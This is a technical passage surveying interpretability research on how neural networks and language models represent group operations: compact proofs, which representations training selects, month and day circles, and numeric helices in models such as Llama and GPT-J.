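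A separate verifier based on cosets gave a bound of 0 percent for every network. Its ideal networks had positive margins, but the possible distance to the real networks was larger than those margins. The coset account doesn't specify which values a neuron takes on each coset, so the verifier has to assume the worst case for them.

That assumption can be far too pessimistic. In the circuit with 25 neurons, one for each coset, every neuron is sometimes inactive when it should be active. Because the coset verifier considers each coset separately, it would give the circuit a margin of zero. But the circuit is always right, because its neurons never all fail together. Wu and colleagues accept that a vacuous bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessary.

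For networks this small, we can find out why a proof failed by computing the exact distance D for every pair. If the exact distances are below the margin, the explanation was good enough and the bound was too loose. Otherwise, the ideal network differs too much from the real one. Even a successful proof guarantees only the answers, not the size of the logits, and Wu and colleagues could not extend the method to a meaningful bound on the loss.

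### Proofs for other tasks and larger models

Gross and colleagues developed the method on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The right answer doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, but a trained network's output might, so the proofs allow for the worst order. Checking every input by brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses part of the explanation takes about 2²⁵ and guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy on average. Proofs that use more of the explanation take about 2²¹, but the best of them guarantees 70.2 percent on average.

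Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the ReLU layer of a Pizza network doubles an angle. The neurons for frequency k act like thin rectangles under a curve, and their sum approximates

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where k includes the factor 2π/p. If the n neurons of one frequency are evenly spaced and equally weighted, their simplest error bound works out at about 23/n of the typical output, so it becomes useful once n exceeds 23. In their main network, the average spacing for one frequency implies about 116 neurons, though the spacing was uneven. Yip and colleagues computed such bounds without running the layer on every input, but the bounds cover the layer's output rather than the whole network's accuracy.

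The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that small unexplained errors accumulate. A proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, unless the explanation rules that out. If each layer can double an error, the proof has to allow for ten layers multiplying it by 1,024, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

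*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes a model's activations at many layers with one shared set of features. The paper derives a general proof procedure from crosscoders and applies it to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. The bounds are informative for a single feed-forward layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

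Other recent work makes narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates with local error measures to individual blocks of a pretrained transformer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a mechanism persists under input changes within set limits, but one of its case studies uses a model with only 1,218 parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) is the closest to a symmetry test, because the claims it checks with automated solvers include whether task-irrelevant changes leave a circuit's output unchanged. A solver can also return a counterexample, an input where the claim fails, which is more useful than a vacuous bound.

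### Choosing the next test

| Test | A pass supports | A failure may mean | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the inputs and compare logits | The outputs have the symmetry, whatever the mechanism | Wrong group, training data that break the symmetry, or memorisation | After a pass, ablations; after a failure, other groups, and training pairs against unseen pairs |
| Remove the predicted components | The network needs them | Wrong irreps, or a second circuit that does the same job | Keep only those components |
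| Keep only the predicted components | They are enough to solve the task | Incomplete circuit, such as a missing irrep | Restore the other components one at a time |
| Flip signs or change the activation function | Features that rival mechanisms may share | Wrong account of how the neurons combine | The same change where the explanation can't hold |
| Substitute the ideal weights | The explanation is complete enough to run | Incomplete circuit, or wrong values for some weights | After a pass, a compact proof; after a failure, one set of weights at a time |
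| Compact proof | The explanation accounts for at least the guaranteed share of right answers | Incomplete circuit or loose bound | The exact distance between the real and ideal networks |

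## Predicting which representations training will select, and in what order

All the tests so far begin with a trained network. It would be more useful to know before training which irreps a network will use. Chughtai and colleagues tried to predict this, but their prediction failed.

They measured an irrep's complexity by its dimension and expected networks to tend to learn simple ones. In S_5, the smallest irreps that can solve the task alone are the two 4-dimensional ones, standard and standard × sign. They therefore expected networks to learn one or both of these, with equal frequency, and nothing larger. They trained 50 networks from different random seeds. The networks learned sign and standard most often. Standard × sign and the two 5-dimensional irreps appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the 6-dimensional irrep never appeared. Networks most commonly had two key irreps,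 but some had more. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

The order in which networks learned the representations also varied, except that the sign representation consistently came first. The main network learned sign by about epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. A network trained with another seed generalised using the standard representation, stalled while it learned a 5-dimensional irrep around epoch 100,000, and then improved again.

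Chughtai and colleagues describe this outcome with two versions of "universality". Strong universality means that all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, while weak universality means that they share underlying principles but differ in the details. The paper's counts are evidence against the strong version. Chughtai and colleagues took matrix multiplication to be the shared principle. Later researchers have disputed this, but the finding that each neuron uses a single irrep has held up.

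### Why standard beats standard × sign

Standard × sign should have an advantage over standard. Both 4-dimensional characters equal 4 at the right answer, but the highest value at a wrong answer is 2 for standard and only 1 for standard × sign. Standard × sign therefore separates the right answer from the wrong ones better for the same size of weights. This advantage can disappear once a network has learned sign, because sign lowers the score of answers one swap away. But that would only make the two irreps equal, so it doesn't explain why standard was clearly ahead.

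Wu and colleagues explain the difference by the size of each irrep's smallest ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. The standard irrep needs only five vectors, one per object. Under standard × sign, an odd permutation also reverses the vectors, so the set must include their negatives, for a total of ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, which means 5² = 25 neurons for standard and 10² = 100 for standard × sign. Wu and colleagues propose that how often a network learns an irrep depends on the size of its smallest ρ-set, not on its dimension.

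We can extend the comparison to the other irreps. The size of a ρ-set is 120 divided by the number of permutations that fix a given vector in it, so the smallest ρ-set comes from the largest subgroup that fixes some nonzero vector.

| Irrep of S_5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed | Learned in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 | Most often |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | Most often |
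| Standard × sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Five-dimensional, A | 5 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Five-dimensional, B | 5 | 6 | 36 | Less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

The top and bottom of the table fit well. A complete circuit for the 6-dimensional irrep would need more than three times the 128 neurons available. But the two 5-dimensional irreps appeared about equally often, even though the second needs only 36 neurons and so should have been much more common than the first and nearly as common as the standard irrep.

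Chughtai and colleagues also varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. If neurons were the limiting resource, circuits that need 100 of them should have been much rarer in the smallest networks. But some small networks learned sign early and later dropped it for a larger irrep, as if they had run out of neurons. The size of the ρ-set may well explain the preference for standard, but it isn't yet a general rule for predicting which irreps networks learn.

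### Why a neuron settles on one irrep

He et al. take a more theoretical approach and analyse training itself. Each neuron in their network squares l(a) + r(b) and multiplies the result by u(c), where l, r and u are the neuron's weight functions. They train it on the complete multiplication table. In the first stage, the three functions change direction but keep a length of 1, and a small fixed factor keeps all the logits near zero. In the second stage, the directions stay fixed and only the factor grows.

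Near-zero logits make the problem tractable. The network gives every answer almost the same probability, so the neurons hardly influence each other. Each one independently increases the average of l(a)r(b)u(ab) over all input pairs, after subtracting the functions' means. In Fourier terms, up to a constant, this average is

$$\Omega=\sum_{\rho\neq 1} d_\rho\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat u(\rho)^{*}\,\hat r(\rho)\,\hat l(\rho)\big),$$

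where the sum leaves out the trivial irrep, the star means conjugate transpose, and the transform uses ρ(g)⁻¹. The margin argument for modular addition contains a similar sum of three-way products.

He et al. prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron ends up in a single nontrivial irrep, together with its complex conjugate. The three Fourier matrices also become rank one and align, so that û is a positive multiple of r̂l̂. The proof classifies every other point where training could stop. Some can be reached only from a probability-zero set of starting weights, and the rest are unstable, so a random start almost never leads to them.

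For an irrep with real matrices, rank one and alignment mean that

$$l(a)=p^\top\rho(a)v,\qquad r(b)=v^\top\rho(b)q,\qquad u(c)=p^\top\rho(c)q$$

up to positive factors. Apart from signs, this is the form that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks. Marchetti and colleagues, whose own construction in *Sequential Group Composition* also uses rank-one matrices, call the two findings "essentially" equivalent. But the ρ-set account also requires p and q to come from a finite set, and Ω is the same for all unit vectors p, q and v. A random start would therefore almost never produce neurons that are constant on cosets of a large subgroup. The cosets in trained ReLU networks must come from something that this theory leaves out.

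The theorem also does not fully cover the training it describes. The convergence result applies to the small-logit approximation over unlimited time, but the proof that real training stays close to this approximation covers only a finite time, and its error bound grows exponentially.

To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained a network on a non-commutative group with 21 elements, which has both 1-dimensional and 3-dimensional irreps. Each of the 20 strongest neurons used one irrep and its conjugate. The Fourier matrices approached rank one and the predicted alignment. Accuracy reached 100 percent, although the theory proves perfect accuracy only for certain commutative groups.

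### Which irrep wins

For commutative groups, the competition inside a neuron is simple enough to follow. Let α_j be the strength of frequency j in the neuron's weights. If the input and output functions start with equal strengths at each frequency and their phases already match, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k}\;\propto\;\alpha_j-\alpha_k.$$

The stronger frequency's lead over the weaker one grows, so the frequency that was strongest at the start comes to dominate. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the starting weights might contain "lottery tickets" that reveal which features a network will learn, and in this case they do.

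He et al. prove their results about frequency competition and phases separately. The first result assumes that the phases match, and the second assumes that only one frequency is present. In ordinary training, frequencies compete while their phases are still changing, so a strong frequency with badly mismatched phases could lose to a weaker one.

Random starting weights give every frequency the same chance of being strongest. For commutative groups with an odd number of elements, He and colleagues prove that a neuron is equally likely to end in any nontrivial irrep. In this proof both inputs share one embedding, so squaring l(a) + l(b) produces l(a)² and l(b)² as well as the useful product. These squared terms raise the logits for 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the logit for the right answer, 8, rises by two units, while those for 6 and 10 rise by one each. The network still always answers correctly,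 but shifting one input doesn't simply shift the logits by the same amount.

For non-commutative groups there is no such theorem. In an experiment on S_4, He and colleagues found that larger irreps ended up with more neurons, even though the largest possible Ω is lower for larger irreps. They attribute this to the starting weights, in which larger irreps have larger shares. In S_4, each 3-dimensional irrep starts with 9/24 of the weight and the sign irrep with 1/24.

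The only properties of an irrep that matter in the formula for Ω are its dimension and its type, meaning whether and how it can be written with real matrices. Swapping the Fourier coefficients of two irreps with the same dimension and type changes neither Ω nor the distribution of the starting weights, so training should select them equally often. This explains why, modulo 15, neurons used all the frequencies almost equally, even though the task's symmetries don't determine the balance between the three families.

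The same argument predicts a tie between standard and standard × sign for S_5. The 6-dimensional irrep should also do well, because it has the largest starting share, 30 percent. Neither prediction holds in the 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues. The preference for standard must therefore depend on something this analysis omits, such as ReLU, weight decay, incomplete data or a limited number of neurons.

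### The order of learning

Marchetti and colleagues study the order in which a whole network learns irreps. The network takes a sequence of k group elements and learns to output their product. Each element is encoded as a rearranged copy of one fixed vector x. The network has two layers and a polynomial activation of degree k. Training starts from vanishingly small weights and minimises the squared error.

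From such a start, neurons stay close to zero for a long time while they turn towards whatever would reduce the remaining error fastest. Then some of them grow abruptly and the loss drops. The result is a staircase, with a new irrep at each step. The next irrep is the one with the highest score

$$S(\rho)=\frac{\lVert\hat x(\rho)\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, d_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}},$$

where ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the most that the matrix x̂(ρ) can stretch a vector, and C_ρ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for the others.

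For S_3 with a one-hot encoding shifted to mean zero, the vector x is 5/6 at the identity and −1/6 elsewhere, and ‖x̂‖ is 1 for both the sign and standard representations. Sign scores 1 for any k, and standard scores 2^{−(k−1)/2}, so the network should learn sign first.

A small change to the encoding can reverse the order. If x is 29/30 at the identity, −1/6 at each swap and −7/30 at each three-cycle, ‖x̂‖ rises to 1.2 for the standard representation and stays at 1 for the sign representation.

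| Sequence length k | Sign, either encoding | Standard, one-hot | Standard, altered encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the altered encoding, the network should learn the standard irrep first for pairs and triples but the sign irrep first for longer sequences. Comparing k = 2 with k = 5 would be a demanding test, because a general preference for simple irreps can't explain the reversal.

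Marchetti and colleagues tested the one-hot case. The network learned the sign irrep first, and the delay before it learned the 2-dimensional irrep grew with sequence length k, as predicted. But they also raised the scale of the starting weights from 2 × 10⁻⁷ at k = 2 to 2 × 10⁻³ at k = 5, so sequence length wasn't the only variable that changed.

For pairs in S_5, the scores are 1 for sign, 0.50 for both 4-dimensional irreps, 0.45 for both 5-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the 6-dimensional one. The high score for sign fits its early appearance. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the rest of the order was hard to detect because the other scores are so close. The scores can't explain why standard came ahead of standard × sign, because those two tie. For one-hot addition modulo 113, all 56 frequencies tie, so the formula predicts no order.

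This could be compatible with the S_4 experiment, where more neurons ended up in larger irreps. For k = 2 and one-hot encoding, the score is proportional to the largest possible Ω, so both theories use the same quantity. In the analysis by He and colleagues, every neuron keeps a fixed length, so a higher Ω gives it no advantage over the others. When lengths can grow, neurons with a higher Ω grow sooner, so a few neurons in small irreps could reduce the loss first, even if most neurons end up in larger ones.

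The theorem about scores identifies the direction dormant neurons tend toward. To derive the whole staircase, Marchetti and colleagues also assume that newly active neurons stay in their irrep while they reduce the loss. In their measurements, this assumption holds approximately, and more closely when the starting weights are smaller.

### Why long sequences need depth

A two-layer network has to multiply all k inputs in a single step. With squaring, two neurons can multiply two numbers, since 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)². With cubing, three numbers take four neurons:

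$$24xyz=(x+y+z)^3-(x+y-z)^3-(x-y+z)^3+(x-y-z)^3$$

Multiplying k numbers takes 2^{k−1} neurons that each compute a k-th power, and cannot be done with fewer. For cyclic groups of order n, Marchetti and colleagues show that a width of (k + 1)2^{k−1}⌊n/2⌋ is enough. For n = 22, this is 66 neurons for pairs but 2,464 for sequences of six.

They trained 2,205 networks on cyclic groups of up to 22 elements, with sequences of two to six elements and up to 378 neurons. The results were consistent with this boundary, although some networks below it found good partial solutions.

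Deeper networks can exploit associativity. A recurrent network can keep a running product and multiply in one new element at a time, with a width that doesn't depend on k. A network with several layers can multiply neighbouring pairs, then pairs of results, so eight elements take three layers. Both constructions compute each irrep separately.

Marchetti and colleagues prove that these solutions exist but not that training finds them. Recurrent networks trained on C_n × C_n (pairs of numbers added separately modulo n) learned one irrep at a time, and the weights between steps became approximately block diagonal by irrep. This is partial evidence that training can find the recurrent solution.

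### How far the theorems are from ordinary training

| | He and colleagues | Marchetti and colleagues | S_5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Squaring | Polynomial of degree k | ReLU |
| Training data | Complete table | All sequences | 40 percent of the table |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, with logits near zero | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Weight decay | None | None | Yes |

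The choice of activation may be the smaller problem. On cyclic groups, Marchetti and colleagues found that ReLU networks learned irreps in a similar order to polynomial ones. Tanh networks did too for k = 3, but for k = 2 they seemed to learn several irreps closer together in time. Tanh has no squared term in its expansion around zero, so the theorem's mechanism isn't available for k = 2.

A larger problem is that both theories assume the network trains on the whole table. This leaves no unseen pairs, so neither theory can explain memorisation or the delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking. He et al. list both grokking and the split into training and test data as open problems. Their result that each neuron uses one irrep matches ReLU networks trained on part of the table, but their account of which irreps training selects does not.

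### What the symmetry alone predicts

The task's symmetry gives a weaker prediction that needs far fewer assumptions. In modular addition, relabelling a network's inputs and outputs can turn one frequency into another. In other groups, an automorphism (a relabelling that preserves the group's multiplication) can likewise exchange irreps. If the inputs are one-hot, and neither the starting weights nor the random choice of training pairs favours any element, the original and relabelled networks are equally likely to arise. Over many runs, irreps related by an automorphism should therefore appear equally often.

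This holds for ReLU, for any width, and with weight decay. But each run needs a fresh random set of training pairs, because reusing the same set may favour some elements.

The argument predicts nothing for S_5, whose automorphisms leave every irrep unchanged, but S_6 is different. It has 15 swaps, such as (1 2), and 15 triple swaps, such as (1 2)(3 4)(5 6), and an "outer" automorphism exchanges the two kinds. Comparing characters shows which irreps it exchanges:

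| Irreps exchanged | Dimension | Characters at a swap | Characters at a triple swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and its partner | 5 | 3 and −1 | −1 and 3 |
| Standard × sign and its partner | 5 | −3 and 1 | 1 and −3 |
| The two 10-dimensional irreps | 10 | 2 and −2 | −2 and 2 |

The other five irreps of S_6 stay the same. The first row is the most surprising because the standard irrep describes where each of the six objects goes, while its partner has no such simple description. But the network receives only labels for the 720 permutations, so nothing in its input favors the standard irrep over its partner.

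Published counts test the prediction for cyclic groups. McCracken and colleagues' networks trained modulo 89 use frequencies nearly equally, which supports the prediction.

For S_6, Chughtai and colleagues trained only four networks per architecture, which is far too few. Even in 50 runs, the counts of two irreps that each appear about half the time will typically differ by about five by chance. The 100 S_6 networks that Stander and colleagues trained would be a more useful sample if someone sorted them by irrep. A test on A_5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, would take less compute, and an automorphism of A_5 exchanges its two 3-dimensional irreps.

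Counts on S_6 could also help decide between the other explanations. The small-logit analysis predicts that all four 5-dimensional irreps should be equally common. The size of the smallest ρ-set predicts that standard and its partner, which need 36 neurons each, should be more common than the other two, which need 144 each. Both predictions respect the symmetry, so neither explanation could account for standard being more common than its own partner. If that happened, the first thing to check would be whether all the runs had used the same training pairs.

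## Circles, helices and shortcuts in language models

In every case so far, the researchers knew the group because they had chosen the task. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from ordinary text, and nobody tells it that the months repeat in a cycle of twelve. Yet many language models arrange the twelve months in a circle, much as a small network trained on addition modulo 12 might. Showing that a model adds months by rotating around this circle requires separate evidence for three claims: that the circle is present, that the model uses it, and that the model uses it to add modulo 12.

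### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a symmetry of the text, not of any task. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them, so March and April are about as strongly associated as August and September. For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them near each other, and let P_iP_j be what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Their association is

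$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as chance.

The simplest word embeddings give each word one fixed vector. Training them approximately factorises this table, so the dot product of two words' vectors is close to the entry for that pair. The eigenvectors of the table determine how the vectors are arranged.

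If we number the months 0 to 11, the symmetry means that M_ij = C(i − j), where C repeats every 12 months and C(d) = C(−d). As with a linear layer that respects shifts, multiplying this 12×12 table by a wave of frequency k returns the same wave times a number, here

$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{11}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}.$$

Every wave is therefore an eigenvector of the table. Because C(d) = C(−d), the cosine and sine have equal eigenvalues for each k from 1 to 5. Along the pair with k = 1, month i has the coordinates √(λ₁/6)·cos(2πi/12) and √(λ₁/6)·sin(2πi/12), which places the months evenly around a circle.

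The symmetry doesn't determine which wave is the largest. Suppose the association halves with each month of separation, from 1 for a month with itself to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The eigenvalues are then:

| Frequency k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_k | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Subtracting the average month vector removes frequency 0. The largest remaining component is the frequency-1 pair, which forms the circle and accounts for 44 percent of the remaining variance, while the frequency-2 pair accounts for 22 percent. If the association halved with each step of five months instead, frequency 5 would be the largest component, and consecutive months would be 150 degrees apart. So the symmetry explains why the components are waves, but the calendar order depends on neighbouring months appearing together most often. In addition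 modulo a prime, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another.

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for 25,000 words from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The months formed the predicted circle, except for May, which is also a verb. They left May out when computing the axes. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, May fell on the circle once the prompt made clear that the word was a month. The frequency-2 wave also appeared and bent the circle into a saddle. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. It predicted open curves for calendar years, which don't repeat. The measured curves had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the symmetry partly fails.

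Karkada and colleagues then removed the supposed cause by setting all 144 month–month entries to 0, as if the months were unrelated. They left the rest of the table's 625 million entries unchanged. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words can't store every entry of the table, so it keeps the patterns that many words share. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words restored the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not.

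The circle can therefore form without the month–month table, even though the table's symmetry predicts the shape. The broader explanation is harder to refute, because a full test would have to remove the seasons from the whole vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues also ran the removal only on word embeddings. For Gemma, their evidence is that the model's representations of the months have the predicted shape.

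### Reading a month from the circle

If word statistics are enough to produce the circle, a model can have one without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is an example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched its activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They then asked GPT-2 questions such as what day is two days after Monday. It got 8 of 49 right for days and 10 of 144 for months, while guessing would get about 7 and 12.

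The circles are unlikely to be accidents. Seven random points in a plane have a 1 in 360 chance of following the order of the week, in either direction, and twelve have a 1 in 20 million chance of following the order of the months. A good fit from a trained probe is weaker evidence, because Engels and colleagues fitted their circles within the five main directions of the activations. If all five distinguish between days, a probe would explain about five sixths of the variance even for random points.

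Two larger models could answer the questions. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right for days and 125 of 144 for months, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circle, Engels and colleagues moved a prompt's point on it to another day's position. They replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all prompts, so that only the circle carried information about the day in that activation.

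In the early layers, the intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. At layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new day was on average 2.58 logits above the original answer, or odds of about 13 to 1. The plane that the sparse autoencoder had found without using these questions worked nearly as well, at 2.01 logits. So these models use the circle to get the starting day. The result doesn't show how they add, because any method of addition needs the starting day.

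Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that it does not in Llama-3.1-8B. Stating a time of day moved a day's point on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

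Moving the point around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 hardly changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly in between. The model therefore seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. This fits the group-theoretic account, because C_7 has only seven elements. The account includes points between the days only if we also assume that the underlying group is continuous.

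### Numbers: waves and a line

Ordinary addition never wraps around, so its group is the integers, which are infinite. Waves of any period still work as representations, since adding 1 rotates each of them by a fixed angle. The integers also allow something that no finite group does. Adding 1 turns the pair (n, 1) into (n + 1, 1), which is multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}n+1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}n\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

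This matrix doesn't split into two 1×1 blocks in any basis. A model of ordinary addition can therefore combine circles with a straight line, which gives a helix.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74 percent accuracy. They found waves in the layers' contributions to the logits, with periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much longer ones. For 15 + 93, the long waves raise the logits of answers near 108, and the period-10 wave raises those of answers that end in 8. The long waves only have to be precise enough to separate 108 from 98 and 118, the nearest other numbers that end in 8.

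They tested this by removing the long waves from the attention layers, or the short waves from the feed-forward layers, and neither change affected performance. They concluded that the feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer while the attention layers mainly compute remainders. The same network trained on addition from scratch had no such waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy when it started with the pre-trained number embeddings.

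Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the full helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had extra training on sums. Their formula has nine terms, one for the line and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used it in activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another and measures how much the model's answer shifts to match. Instead of the real activation, they patched in the formula's value for a number. The figures below are for GPT-J and give the largest rise, over all layers, in the logit of the answer that would be correct for the patched-in number.

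| What they copied in | a + b | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| The helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| The nine main directions of the activations | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix did better than the directions in which the activations vary most, so it captures what addition depends on. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Any experiment of this kind should include this control. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than those directions, so the activations must contain something else that matters for that task.

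Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for a + b at the last position of the prompt, and concluded that all three models use the Clock algorithm. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a helix for the sum shows how the model stores its answer but not how it combined the inputs. In the small networks for modular addition, both the Clock and the Pizza produced waves in a + b.

### Spikes without remainders

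A Fourier spectrum can have the expected spikes even when the embeddings are useless for arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in every language model they examined, and also in classical word embeddings. Even the spectrum of how often each number appears in the training text had these spikes.

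They then trained several networks of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 modulo 10. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored close to 0, although its period-10 spikes were larger than the transformer's.

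Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe cannot beat chance without power at the relevant frequencies, but that no amount of power guarantees success. For example, a feature that equals 1 for multiples of 10 and 0 for all other numbers has strong spikes at period 10, but it only separates numbers ending in 0 from the rest, so the best probe identifies the last digit correctly 20 percent of the time. In the LSTM, the average embeddings for the ten last digits differed, but the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much along the directions separating those averages that the classes overlapped.

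They also retrained the transformer on altered text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs, the spikes remained but the probe did no better than chance. When they moved whole sequences of numbers into other documents, the score modulo 10 fell from 85 to 29. Word frequencies are therefore enough to produce the spikes, but usable remainders depend on which numbers appear in which contexts. Unlike the test on months, this experiment changed the training data of a real language model.

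In models trained only on addition, the way text is split into tokens can create a group that ordinary addition lacks. Fu and colleagues used tokens that hold up to three digits. In sums of nine-digit numbers, each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, plus a possible carry. Probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When every number and sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around, so the examples were equally compatible with addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111. The learned frequencies then varied with the random seed and the training method, and the probes stayed near chance.

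Changing the number base had a similar effect. After training on base-15 sums, probes were perfect modulo 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 they stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 split into coprime factors (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), while 16 does not. The group alone doesn't predict this failure, because C_16 has a wave that separates odd from even numbers just as C_10 does.

### Llama adds months in base ten

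If a model adds months as elements of C_12, every wave it uses must repeat after 12 months, so the possible periods are 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months. The model should also treat sums of 9 and 21 the same way, since both mean September.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?". For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model got 82 percent right for months, 92 percent for days and 97 percent for hours. The errors are evidence against exact addition in C_12. Most of them occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December, whereas addition on a circle has no endpoint to pass.

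To find where the model adds the offset to the month, they searched for small sets of directions that they could copy from one prompt to another to transfer the starting month, the offset or the answer. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could transfer the month and the offset more than 95 percent of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the month had dropped by about 80 percentage points, and the rate for the answer was close to 100 percent. At this stage, there was no recognisable circle of months at the position where the model combines the two inputs. A circle for the answer appeared there only in layers 22 to 25.

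Feucht and colleagues then copied the layer-18 answer from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. Copying from "Six months after August" made the model output 14, because August is the eighth month. The model output the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, and the patch never made it output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September. Copying from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February.

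The waves at this layer had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Adding 12 turns a period-10 wave by 1.2 rotations, leaving it 72 degrees from where it started, so this wave can't belong to C_12. But all six periods divide 100, so they are waves on C_100, the group of two-digit decimal numbers. This fits the patching results, where the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, because those are the same element of C_100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to track hundreds in these tasks.

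| Claim about the circle of months | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is present | Look for calendar order, and compare with shuffled labels | Present in GPT-2, which answers at chance level |
| The model uses it | Move the point on the circle, average out everything else and see whether the answer follows | It follows in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
| The model uses it to add modulo 12 | Compare internal sums that differ by 12 | They differ in Llama-3.1-8B, which first adds in base ten |

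The results of the intervention by Engels and colleagues and the patching by Feucht and colleagues are compatible, because a model can read "August" from the circle, convert it to 8, add in base ten and convert the result back into a month. Someone who had predicted C_12 from the task would have found the circle in the embeddings and seen the prediction pass the first intervention, but would still have been wrong about the calculation. The evidence for the calculation comes from a single model, and only from questions that add forwards.

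The last step, converting the sum to a month, is the least understood. When the model answered a month question wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching showed that it had still computed the right sum (here 30) in 63 percent of cases. A true reduction modulo 12 should work equally well for 30 and 14. A partial lookup table, with reliable entries only for common sums, would explain these failures, but Feucht and colleagues did not study how this step works.

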